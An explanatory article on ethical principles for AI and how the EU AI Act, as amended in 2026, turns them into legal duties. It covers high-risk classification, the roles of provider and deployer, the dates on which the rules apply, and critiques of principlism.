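# Ethical principles and legal duties for high-stakes AI and autonomous systems

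## The guidance, the laws and the parties they address

Ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) are general statements that people should build and use AI systems safely, fairly, in a way that others can understand, and under human control, with somebody answerable for the results. Governments, companies and expert groups have published many of them since the late 2010s, as organisations began using AI systems to help make decisions that seriously affect people. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, and banks use them to score borrowers. Hospitals and police forces use them too, and some cars drive themselves. Several of these principles have since become law in the European Union, chiefly through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the EU amended in July 2026.

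### Guidance and binding law

A principle is a general value, such as fairness, that does not determine what anyone must do in a given case. An obligation sets out who must act, what they must do and what happens if they fail to do it. Guidance consists mostly of principles, often with advice on how to apply them. A company that ignores guidance may lose customers or damage its reputation, but no authority can fine it for that alone. If the company breaks a binding law, an authority can fine it or order its product off the market.

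Most of what regulators around the world have written about AI is non-binding guidance, such as ethics guidelines and recommendations. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, contrasts this guidance with the EU's decision to adopt binding rules, though some other countries now have AI laws too.

The EU chose its strongest legal form, a regulation, which applies to companies and citizens as it stands. A directive sets an aim that each member state then writes into its own law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, ends with the standard formula that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States."

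A regulation begins with numbered recitals that give the legislators' reasons, followed by the articles. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals are not binding and cannot create a duty that no article contains. The passages of the AI Act that mention ethical guidelines by name are mostly recitals.

### The 2019 Ethics Guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The group wrote about ethics and robustness and left lawfulness to existing law.

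It started from four principles. Respect for human autonomy means that people who deal with an AI system keep control over their own decisions, free of manipulation or coercion. Prevention of harm covers harm to dignity and mental integrity as well as physical injury. Fairness is both substantive (benefits and costs are justly distributed, without unfair bias) and procedural (people can contest a decision and obtain redress). Explicability means that the people responsible for a system are open about its purpose and abilities and can, as far as possible, explain its decisions to those affected.

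The group acknowledged that these principles can conflict. Its example was predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime. The forecasts may help to prevent harm, but the surveillance behind them reduces people's liberty. The Guidelines give no formula for resolving such conflicts. They advise developers to reason about the trade-off and document it, which is sensible but allows two conscientious developers to reach opposite answers.

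From the four principles the group derived seven requirements, which are closer to practice:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions about the system, and someone oversees it.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** developers protect personal data and look after the quality of the data and access to it.
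- **Transparency:** people know that they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, and get explanations suited to them.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible and involve the people with a stake in it.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the benefits extend to society at large and to future generations.
- **Accountability:** somebody answers for the system and its outputs, outsiders can audit it, and injured people can obtain redress.

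An assessment list came with the requirements. Organisations tested it between June and December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum. In July 2020 the group issued the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), as a document and a prototype web tool. Developers answer questions such as whether their firm has a procedure for avoiding unfair bias in its data and design. Only the developer checks the answers, and a firm that answers "no" to every question can still sell the system.

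The Guidelines nonetheless influenced later EU legislation. In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI regulation, which it describes as largely inspired by the Expert Group's work, and in 2021 it proposed the law that became the AI Act. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces what remains of the Guidelines in the final text to three recitals. Recital 7 mentions that the Act should take them into account, recital 27 invites others to put the seven requirements into practice, and recital 165 encourages providers to adopt further measures voluntarily. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the requirements "seven non-binding ethical principles", although the Guidelines List four principles separately from the seven requirements. Failing to follow the Guidelines is therefore not in itself a breach of EU law. A requirement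 is binding only where an article of the Act or another law contains a matching obligation.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* also objects on philosophical grounds that the Guidelines assume people can trust an AI system itself, an assumption the paper calls non-trivial. One might well hold that people can only rely on a machine, and that trust belongs to the people behind it. The dispute has less bearing on the law than it may seem to, because the Act places obligations only on persons and organisations.

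### The OECD principles and the UNESCO recommendation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019 and revised it in 2024. The Recommendation sets out five principles for those who build and run AI systems: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations on government policy. It is not legally binding, but the OECD's definition of an AI system is widely used, and the AI Act's definition follows it closely.

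UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of all 193 of its member states at the time. The Recommendation is broader than the OECD text, also covering the environment, gender, culture and education. It is also blunter in places, and states that governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Member states agree to report on what they have done to implement it, but UNESCO cannot penalise those that do little.

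### How the AI Act is built

The AI Act has 113 articles in thirteen chapters. It covers machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The rules are stricter for riskier uses of AI, and most uses face almost no obligations under the Act.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices in the top risk category, including social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

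Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems, the next category. A provider may sell them only after meeting requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Subject to conditions and exceptions, a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, or if it is a safety-related part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to a further group of products, including cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery. Instead, the separate laws on those products are to impose the requirements on manufacturers.

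The transparency duties in Article 50 do not depend on whether a system is high-risk. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. These models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The EU regulates them by capability because a model with many possible uses can't be graded by the risk of a single use.

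### Provider, deployer and affected person

The following example applies throughout. A software vendor sells an employer a system that reads job applications and ranks the applicants by how well they fit a vacancy. Three hundred people apply for a post, the system ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the first thirty applications and draws up a shortlist. The woman ranked 140th is rejected. This is clearly a high-risk use, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives an "automated job matching and ranking tool" as an example.

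The vendor is the *provider*. The European Commission's online text of the Act's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, even if it charges nothing. A vendor that commissions the software from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is therefore still the provider. If the vendor builds on another company's language model, that company is responsible for the model under the general-purpose rules, and the vendor is responsible for the ranking system.

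The employer is the *deployer*, which means a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The recruiter who operates the system is not a deployer, because she uses it under the employer's authority. An employer that builds a ranking system for its own use, under its own name, is both provider and deployer.

The applicants are *affected persons*. The Act uses this phrase without defining it, even though Article 3 as amended contains 70 definitions. It most naturally means someone whom a system makes decisions about or acts near, which includes both the woman in 140th place and a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. The Act gives affected persons a few rights, such as the right to complain to an authority, but their protection depends mostly on whether the provider and the deployer meet their obligations under it.

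Another important definition is *intended purpose*, the use for which the provider means the system, as shown by its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A vendor that advertises software for ranking candidates therefore cannot rely on a line in the manual that calls it a filing aid.

### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts begin to apply at different times, and the amendment moved the most important dates. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026. The EU published it in its Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The legislators moved the dates mainly because the technical standards companies need were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. The table gives the current dates.

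| Date | What begins to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty on AI literacy, the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; governance; most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
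| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The amendment thus gave the listed uses sixteen more months and the regulated products one more year. Both new dates are fixed and will hold even if the standards are late again. Sources written before the summer of 2026 are likely to give the old date for the listed uses, 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date the amendment was adopted, but the Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

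In December 2026, therefore, the vendor and the employer have few duties under the AI Act. They must avoid the banned practices and take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The amendment softened the literacy duty by stating expressly that no one has to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Data protection and employment equality law also bind both of them, as they did before the AI Act existed.

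Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system placed on the market or put into service before the relevant start date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on, though the bans apply regardless. According to Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the relevant date is that of the first unit of a given "type and model". If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its ranking system in November 2027, it may still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, and the employers who buy them are also exempt. The exemption has no end date for private firms, but if a system is intended for public authorities, such as a ministry's recruitment office, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

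How much this exempts depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply here because a system from before the start date may never have had to go through such an assessment. It also suits a machine sold as a fixed model better than an online service that its vendor retrains every few weeks. A vendor can stay outside the high-risk rules for years if it stops improving its product, but it comes under them at once if it rebuilds the product's ranking method in 2028, for example.

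## What makes an AI system high-stakes

"High-stakes" is the ordinary word for a system whose mistakes can do serious damage, and no law defines it. The stakes depend mostly on how badly the system can harm a single person and whether anyone can undo that harm. They also depend on how many people the system affects and whether those people can avoid it.

Systems often rate high on some of these elements and low on others. A film recommender may serve a hundred million people, but its worst mistake is to recommend a film that someone finds dull. A tool that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first may run in a single hospital, yet an error can kill, and a patient in an ambulance cannot choose another system. The applicant-ranking system is somewhere between the two. The woman in 140th place loses a chance at one job, and she can apply elsewhere. But if most employers in her trade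 buy the same product, she may get the same low ranking from each of them, and she can avoid it only by leaving the trade.

Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission uses these elements to decide whether to add a use to the high-risk list. It weighs, among other factors, how severe the harm could be, how many people are exposed, whether they can realistically opt out, and how easily someone can correct the outcome. Providers classify their own products under Article 6 without weighing these factors, and the result depends mainly on what the product is for. This makes the test more predictable, but it misses a harmful system if its use is not on the list.

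The fullest guide to Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published it on 19 May, missing the Act's deadline of 2 February, as datalawgy noted in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission then extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. A final version does not appear to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the final text of the 2026 amendment, so its chapter on products uses the old definition of a safety component and omits the new treatment of machinery.

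### The product route

An AI system can become high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), requires a system to meet two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before sale. The Annex I laws cover toys, lifts, pressure equipment, medical devices and many other products, including some that people use at home.

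A component can qualify as a safety component because of its purpose or because of the consequences of its failure. A system that monitors gas concentrations in order to shut down equipment qualifies by purpose. The European Commission's example of the second kind is software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The software is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that learns when a family likes the heating on is not a safety component, because its failure leads only to a cold room or a higher bill. The danger must be more than theoretical, and financial loss or reputational damage does not count.

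Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the independent check if it follows harmonised standards (European technical standards written at the Commission's request). In the Commission's view, a toy maker that takes this option still has a high-risk system if its toy contains an AI safety component. The law firm William Fry notes in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) that some companies had hoped for the opposite reading. Under the amendment, however, high-risk status alone does not force manufacturers to hire an independent assessor if their own product law lets them do without one.

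### What the 2026 amendment changed for products

The old definition of a safety component covered both a component's purpose and the consequences of its failure, but did not define "safety function". Under the amended Article 3(14), a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. According to recital 7, the old wording risked extending the high-risk category too far.

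Article 6(1b) narrows the exclusion by bringing back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The combustion optimiser is therefore still a safety component and the heating scheduler still is not, as in the Commission's draft. The amendment mainly gives manufacturers stronger legal support for a reading they could already defend. Because Article 3(14) mentions property and Article 6(1b) does not, lawyers may well argue over an efficiency tool whose failure could ruin a warehouse without putting anyone in danger.

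Under Article 6(1c), a product that needs third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the second condition. A connected thermostat that needs third-party assessment only for its radio transmitter is therefore not high-risk by this route, even if its AI component guards against overheating.

The AI Act now lists machinery in the part of Annex I for products that follow their own laws. A camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes close can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but its requirements will come from the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add these requirements to that regulation, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Where the AI Act still applies directly to products, such as medical devices,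 the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it can limit because the product law already protects people equally well.

### The list of uses in Annex III

The second route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III. The list has eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
| --- | --- |
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely by face or gait; recognising emotions |
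| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education and training | Deciding on admissions; marking; detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruiting; promoting and dismissing; monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits; credit scoring; pricing life and health insurance; emergency triage |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim; weighing evidence |
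| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges; influencing elections |

A system that operates in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes one of the specific uses in the list, which is exhaustive. High-risk status does not make a use lawful, so a police force that buys a high-risk system still needs a legal basis for using it.

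Small differences in use can decide whether a system is high-risk. A system that scores a person for a loan is high-risk, but the European Commission excludes one that assesses a company owner's creditworthiness to back a loan to the company. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, not for the police, so its system does not count as law enforcement. Crime forecasting is high-risk if it assesses people, but falls outside the law-enforcement list if it only maps places. The 2019 Expert Group gave predictive policing as an example of a conflict between preventing harm and protecting liberty. Residents of a heavily policed district cannot opt out of a place-based forecast, so its stakes look considerable by the four ordinary elements.

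Human involvement does not take a listed use off the list. With the ranking system, a recruiter reads thirty applications and makes the shortlist herself. The Commission's draft describes a nearly identical case, in which recruiters can review and override the ranking. The system is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

### The exceptions and why profiling removes them

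Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but do not materially influence the decision. A provider needs to meet only one of four conditions:

- **A narrow procedural task.** The system might sort school applications by the year group applied for, without judging the applicants.
- **An improvement to finished human work.** It might flag contradictions in a decision that an official has already drafted. If it proposes a substantially different decision, it no longer qualifies.
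- **A check for patterns in past decisions.** It might find that a teacher's marks have become unusually harsh. Someone must then properly review the marks before changing any of them.
- **A preparatory task.** It might look up the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim, leaving the claim itself to the official.

The Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Even a system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" fails the first condition, because the labels influence the person who reads the documents. But a provider whose system meets a condition does not have to show separately that the system is harmless.

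A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exceptions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. The exceptions exclude profiling systems because these systems judge people themselves, while all four exceptions are for cases where that judgement is made elsewhere. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody uses the groups to predict or conclude anything about them.

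A system that profiles people loses the exception no matter whom it profiles. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from past recruitment decisions, which could fit the third condition. But it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it loses the exception even though it does not profile the applicants. The ranking system clearly profiles the applicants by estimating how well each fits the job, so its vendor could not use Article 6(3) even if ranking counted as preparation.

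### Three hard cases

Suppose a tool only sorts CVs by date. If it uses the time each email arrived, it follows a fixed rule that a programmer wrote, and it is probably not an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output. If it uses machine learning to find dates in CVs with many different layouts, it probably is one, and the Commission reads the entry on analysing and filtering job applications broadly enough to include it. Whether the tool is high-risk then depends on the exceptions. The draft has no example of sorting by date, but it exempts software that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. Sorting by date of arrival looks equally harmless, but sorting by graduation date orders applicants roughly by age, and a recruiter who stops after thirty CVs will never see the rest. The Commission treats "prioritising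 certain applicants" as a form of evaluation, so a provider whose tool sorts by graduation date will probably lose the exception.

A general chatbot used in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is harder to classify. If the provider markets it for diagnosis, it may be a medical device, in which case the product route applies. If it is not a medical device, Annex III still covers its use in emergency triage. The Commission lists as high-risk a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service, even if it makes no diagnosis. Software that only books medical appointments is outside the list.

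The provider of a general chatbot, though, may never have mentioned triage. The European Commission would look at everything the provider has published about the product. If the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding triage in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a nurse using the product to sort patients. William Fry reads this as a warning to companies that sell general-purpose assistants to businesses.

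The Commission may be stretching the Act here. Article 3 defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. A provider that never mentions triage could argue that it hasn't specified triage as a purpose. The Commission would presumably reply that "use it for anything" does specify a purpose, and that it includes triage. The Court of Justice may have to decide. If a provider has clearly and consistently ruled out triage and a hospital still uses the chatbot for it, the hospital can become subject to the provider's duties because it has changed the purpose.

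The third case is an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, often by operating other software. A recruitment agent might file incoming CVs, check professional licences against an official register, draw up a shortlist and schedule the interviews. The Commission exempts filing, licence checks and scheduling when separate tools do them, but drawing up a shortlist is high-risk. Where the parts work together towards a high-risk purpose, the Commission treats them as one system, and the exemption no longer covers the harmless parts. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting such a system into modules that each look harmless. A scheduling tool can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the choice of candidates.

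This works well for an agent whose steps the provider has fixed in advance, but it is harder to apply to an agent that plans its own steps. If an employer asks a general office agent to "help fill this vacancy", the agent may rank the applicants although nobody configured it to do so. Whether the system counts as high-stakes must then depend mostly on how the provider describes the product, as with the chatbot.

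### Classifying by use or by capability

The case for classifying AI systems by use is that the same technology can be trivial in one setting and dangerous in another. A model that compares texts can match readers with novels or applicants with jobs, but only the second use can deprive someone of a livelihood. Any capability threshold would also miss simple systems that can do great harm, such as a crude scoring formula that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits. The use also determines what a provider should test, because how accurate a system must be depends on what people will decide with it.

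Providers classify their own systems, which is open to objection because they have a financial interest in avoiding the high-risk category. A provider that relies on the exemption in Article 6(3) must write down its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment simplified this registration but kept it. Authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The safeguards are weaker when a provider decides that its product has no listed use at all, because it does not have to register the product and an authority may first learn of it from a complaint. Requiring approval before sale would close this gap, but authorities would have to examine many harmless products, and member states have been slow to set up even the authorities that the present system needs.

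The other objection is that general-purpose systems have no single use. The Act therefore regulates the underlying models by capability, but it still classifies the products built on them by intended purpose. The Commission reads "intended purpose" broadly in an attempt to make the test work for general-purpose products. If that reading stands, many general assistants will be high-risk unless their providers clearly exclude the listed uses wherever they describe the product. If it is rejected, providers can avoid the category by saying little about what their products are for. Neither result is satisfying, but a capability threshold would not solve the problem, because a very capable assistant may be used only to correct spelling. Use seems the better test for decisions about particular people, while capability seems better for dangers that a model brings to every product built on it.

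A fixed list also becomes outdated. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. Covering a serious harm outside those areas would require a new law.

### Military and national-security uses

Article 2(3) excludes some of the highest-stakes systems from the Act, namely those that anyone, including a private contractor, markets or uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Low risk cannot be the reason, because a system that selects targets for a missile would rank near the top on severity and irreversibility. Recital 24 bases the exclusion on the member states' responsibility for national security and on international law, which it calls the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force.

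Whether the Act applies depends largely on the word "exclusively". If a company sells a face-recognition system to both the police and an intelligence service, the European Commission considers the system high-risk, and the provider must meet the requirements. The police have a deployer's duties, while the intelligence service has none. The Act does cover an intelligence service when it carries out ordinary criminal investigations. If the company sells the system only to intelligence services, for work outside law enforcement, the Act does not apply to the system.

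## How ethical principles become legal duties

To turn a principle such as fairness into an obligation that a court can enforce, a legislator has to specify who must comply, what they must do, how much is enough, what counts as proof, and what the penalty is for a breach.

Article 10 of the AI Act turns one part of fairness into a legal duty. The provider, such as the vendor of an applicant-ranking system, must examine its data for possible bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must then take appropriate measures against any such bias it finds. The provider proves compliance through its technical documentation and the conformity assessment. If it fails to comply, an authority can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

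These additions also narrow the principle. An applicant may find it unfair that the system favours people who write fluent CVs. Article 10 requires the vendor to address this preference if it disadvantages applicants of foreign origin, but probably not if it merely favours good writers over bad ones.

### The seven requirements in the AI Act

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems as closely aligned with the 2019 Guidelines, which is true of most of the seven requirements. The table lists the main articles that make each requirement binding. It omits the means of proof (documentation under Article 11 and conformity assessment under Article 43) and the penalties (fines under Article 99), which are much the same for most provider duties.

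| Requirement of 2019 | Bearer and act | Threshold | What is voluntary or left to other laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Provider designs the system so that people can oversee it (14); deployer assigns competent people to do so (26) | Measures in proportion to risk, autonomy and context | Most of "agency", apart from the ban on harmful manipulation (5) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Provider manages risks (9) and ensures accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | "Appropriate" level; acceptable residual risk | Numerical limits |
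| Privacy and data governance | Provider checks the quality and origin of data (10) | Data relevant and "sufficiently representative" | Privacy itself, mostly under the GDPR |
| Transparency | Provider instructs deployers (13) and discloses chatbots (50); deployer informs people (26) and explains some decisions (86) | Deployers can interpret the output | Explanations of most other decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Provider looks for bias (10) and meets accessibility rules (16); some deployers assess effects on fundamental rights (27) | Bias likely to cause the harms named in Article 10 | Diverse teams; involving stakeholders (95) |
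| Societal and environmental well-being | Provider of a general-purpose model documents its energy use (53); provider of a high-risk system reports serious environmental harm (73) | No limit on consumption | Nearly everything else (95) |
| Accountability | Provider runs a quality management system (17) and builds in logging (12); deployer keeps logs (26) | In proportion to the provider's size | Compensation for harm |

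Many of the thresholds rely on words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which still leave much to judgement. The legislators expect technical standards to make the thresholds more precise.

The principle of societal and environmental well-being lost the most binding force. Article 1 includes environmental protection among the Act's aims, but no article obliges the vendor to limit the electricity its ranking system uses. The Commission must ask the standards bodies to work on saving energy, and Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct on the subject. The Act bans a few socially harmful practices, such as social scoring, but does not require the vendor to consider its product's effect on the labour market as a whole. One likely reason is that the Act is structured like product-safety law, which mainly covers harm traceable to a particular product.

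Some of the ethical language also stayed in the Act's recitals. In *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics*, Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026) used eight language models to compare the Act with encyclopaedia descriptions of duty-based, consequence-based and character-based ethics. The recitals were closer in meaning to all three theories than the binding provisions were, and duty-based ethics was the closest to both parts of the Act. This is weak evidence about the Act's moral content, because recitals explain reasons in continuous prose, as encyclopaedias do, and would probably look more similar whatever their moral content.

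### The model from medicine

Starting from a few broad principles is an approach that comes from medical ethics. In 1978 the American Belmont Report set out principles for research on human beings, after the Tuskegee scandal, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. A year later the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which proposed four principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), respect for autonomy, and justice.

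In principlism, none of the four principles (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) automatically outranks the others. Doctors and ethics committees apply them by specification and balancing. They specify a principle by turning it into a narrower rule for a type of case, as when respect for autonomy becomes a duty to obtain informed consent before an operation. They balance principles that conflict, for example when a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life.

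AI4People, a European project with a committee of twelve experts, brought the four principles of medical ethics into AI ethics. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) collected 47 principles from six existing documents and found that the four covered most of them. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (people can understand how the system works) with accountability (someone is responsible for it).

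A month later, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) adopted all five principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The draft credits Beauchamp and Childress in a footnote and derives the principles from fundamental rights. For example, it derives the principle of autonomy from human dignity, and informed consent from autonomy.

The final Guidelines of April 2019 dropped beneficence as a principle but added a requirement on societal and environmental well-being, which had no counterpart among the draft's ten requirements. The duty to do good thus became a requirement instead of a principle, and the Act then left it mostly to voluntary codes.

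### What the agreement between documents conceals

*Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, 88 per cent of them published after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Sustainability, the requirement that later lost most of its force, appeared in only 14. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and found eight common themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, and human control of technology in about two thirds.

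These counts overstate the agreement. Jobin and colleagues grouped terms as different as equality, accessibility, consistency and redress under "justice and fairness", so a company that promises to test its data for bias and a charity that demands a right of appeal each add one to the total. The documents also gave different accounts of what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to implement it. For transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry.

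Jobin and colleagues also note that some measures conflict. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. The documents are also unevenly spread across countries, with 34 from the United States and the United Kingdom and none produced by an African or South American country of its own.

The agreement still helps legislators decide which subjects a law should cover, but it is much less help in deciding what the law should require.

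### Why medicine may be a poor model

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives the best-known argument against relying on principles. He argues that principlism has influenced medicine because medicine has common aims, established professional norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and ways to hold practitioners to account. AI development lacks all four, so the same approach may achieve much less there.

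At a basic level, doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and a company's main fiduciary duties are to its shareholders. Hospitals also have to balance their budgets, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' interests to do so.

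This premise still holds in 2026. The AI Act will require the vendor of the ranking system to protect applicants against certain risks, but not to put their interests ahead of those of the employer who pays for the system. But a law can protect people without creating a fiduciary relationship, as food-safety law does. Mittelstadt wrote that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a unified framework with clear fiduciary duties. The EU now has the framework but not the fiduciary duties.

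Medicine has developed its professional norms over centuries, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never see the people their systems affect. Their professional associations' codes are short and theoretical compared with medicine's. Without a shared tradition, developers have to interpret words like "fairness" for themselves. Mittelstadt calls these "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can rationally disagree about what they require.

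Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police, but the AI Act does not require any developer to hold a licence. The Act comes closer to his proposal that ethics should apply to organisations as well as individuals, because Article 17 requires a provider to set out in writing what its managers and staff are responsible for.

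Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies that translate ethical principles into practice, so doctors rarely reason directly from the principles. Methods for building values into technology existed in 2019, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities. These methods brought values into the discussion but did not ensure that the finished product reflected them.

Many more methods for putting ethical principles into practice exist now than in 2019, which weakens Mittelstadt's premise that AI development lacks proven methods but does not overturn it. *Ethics as a Service* (2021) describes a framework for start-ups that leads from the five AI4People principles through seven contextual interpretations and a set of discussion questions to practical tools, such as software that looks for bias in data. International standards bodies have published a certifiable standard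 for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, and one on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894. But Irigoyen and colleagues find that risk-assessment methods often remain theoretical or confined to one field, without thorough testing in different kinds of organisation.

**Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose her licence and face a malpractice claim. When Mittelstadt wrote, a software engineer who broke a professional code could be expelled from a professional association, but didn't need to be a member to work. Companies also faced few sanctions outside areas such as data protection.

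Of Mittelstadt's premises, the lack of accountability has changed the most on paper. The AI Act provides for fines, lets authorities withdraw products and gives people a right to complain. But the high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody knows how authorities will enforce them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) describes the 2026 amendment as largely cosmetic and thinks it mainly bought the EU time. She objects that the Act overregulates and still demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right that the amendment left those demands largely intact, the accountability Mittelstadt found missing has been delayed but is still coming.

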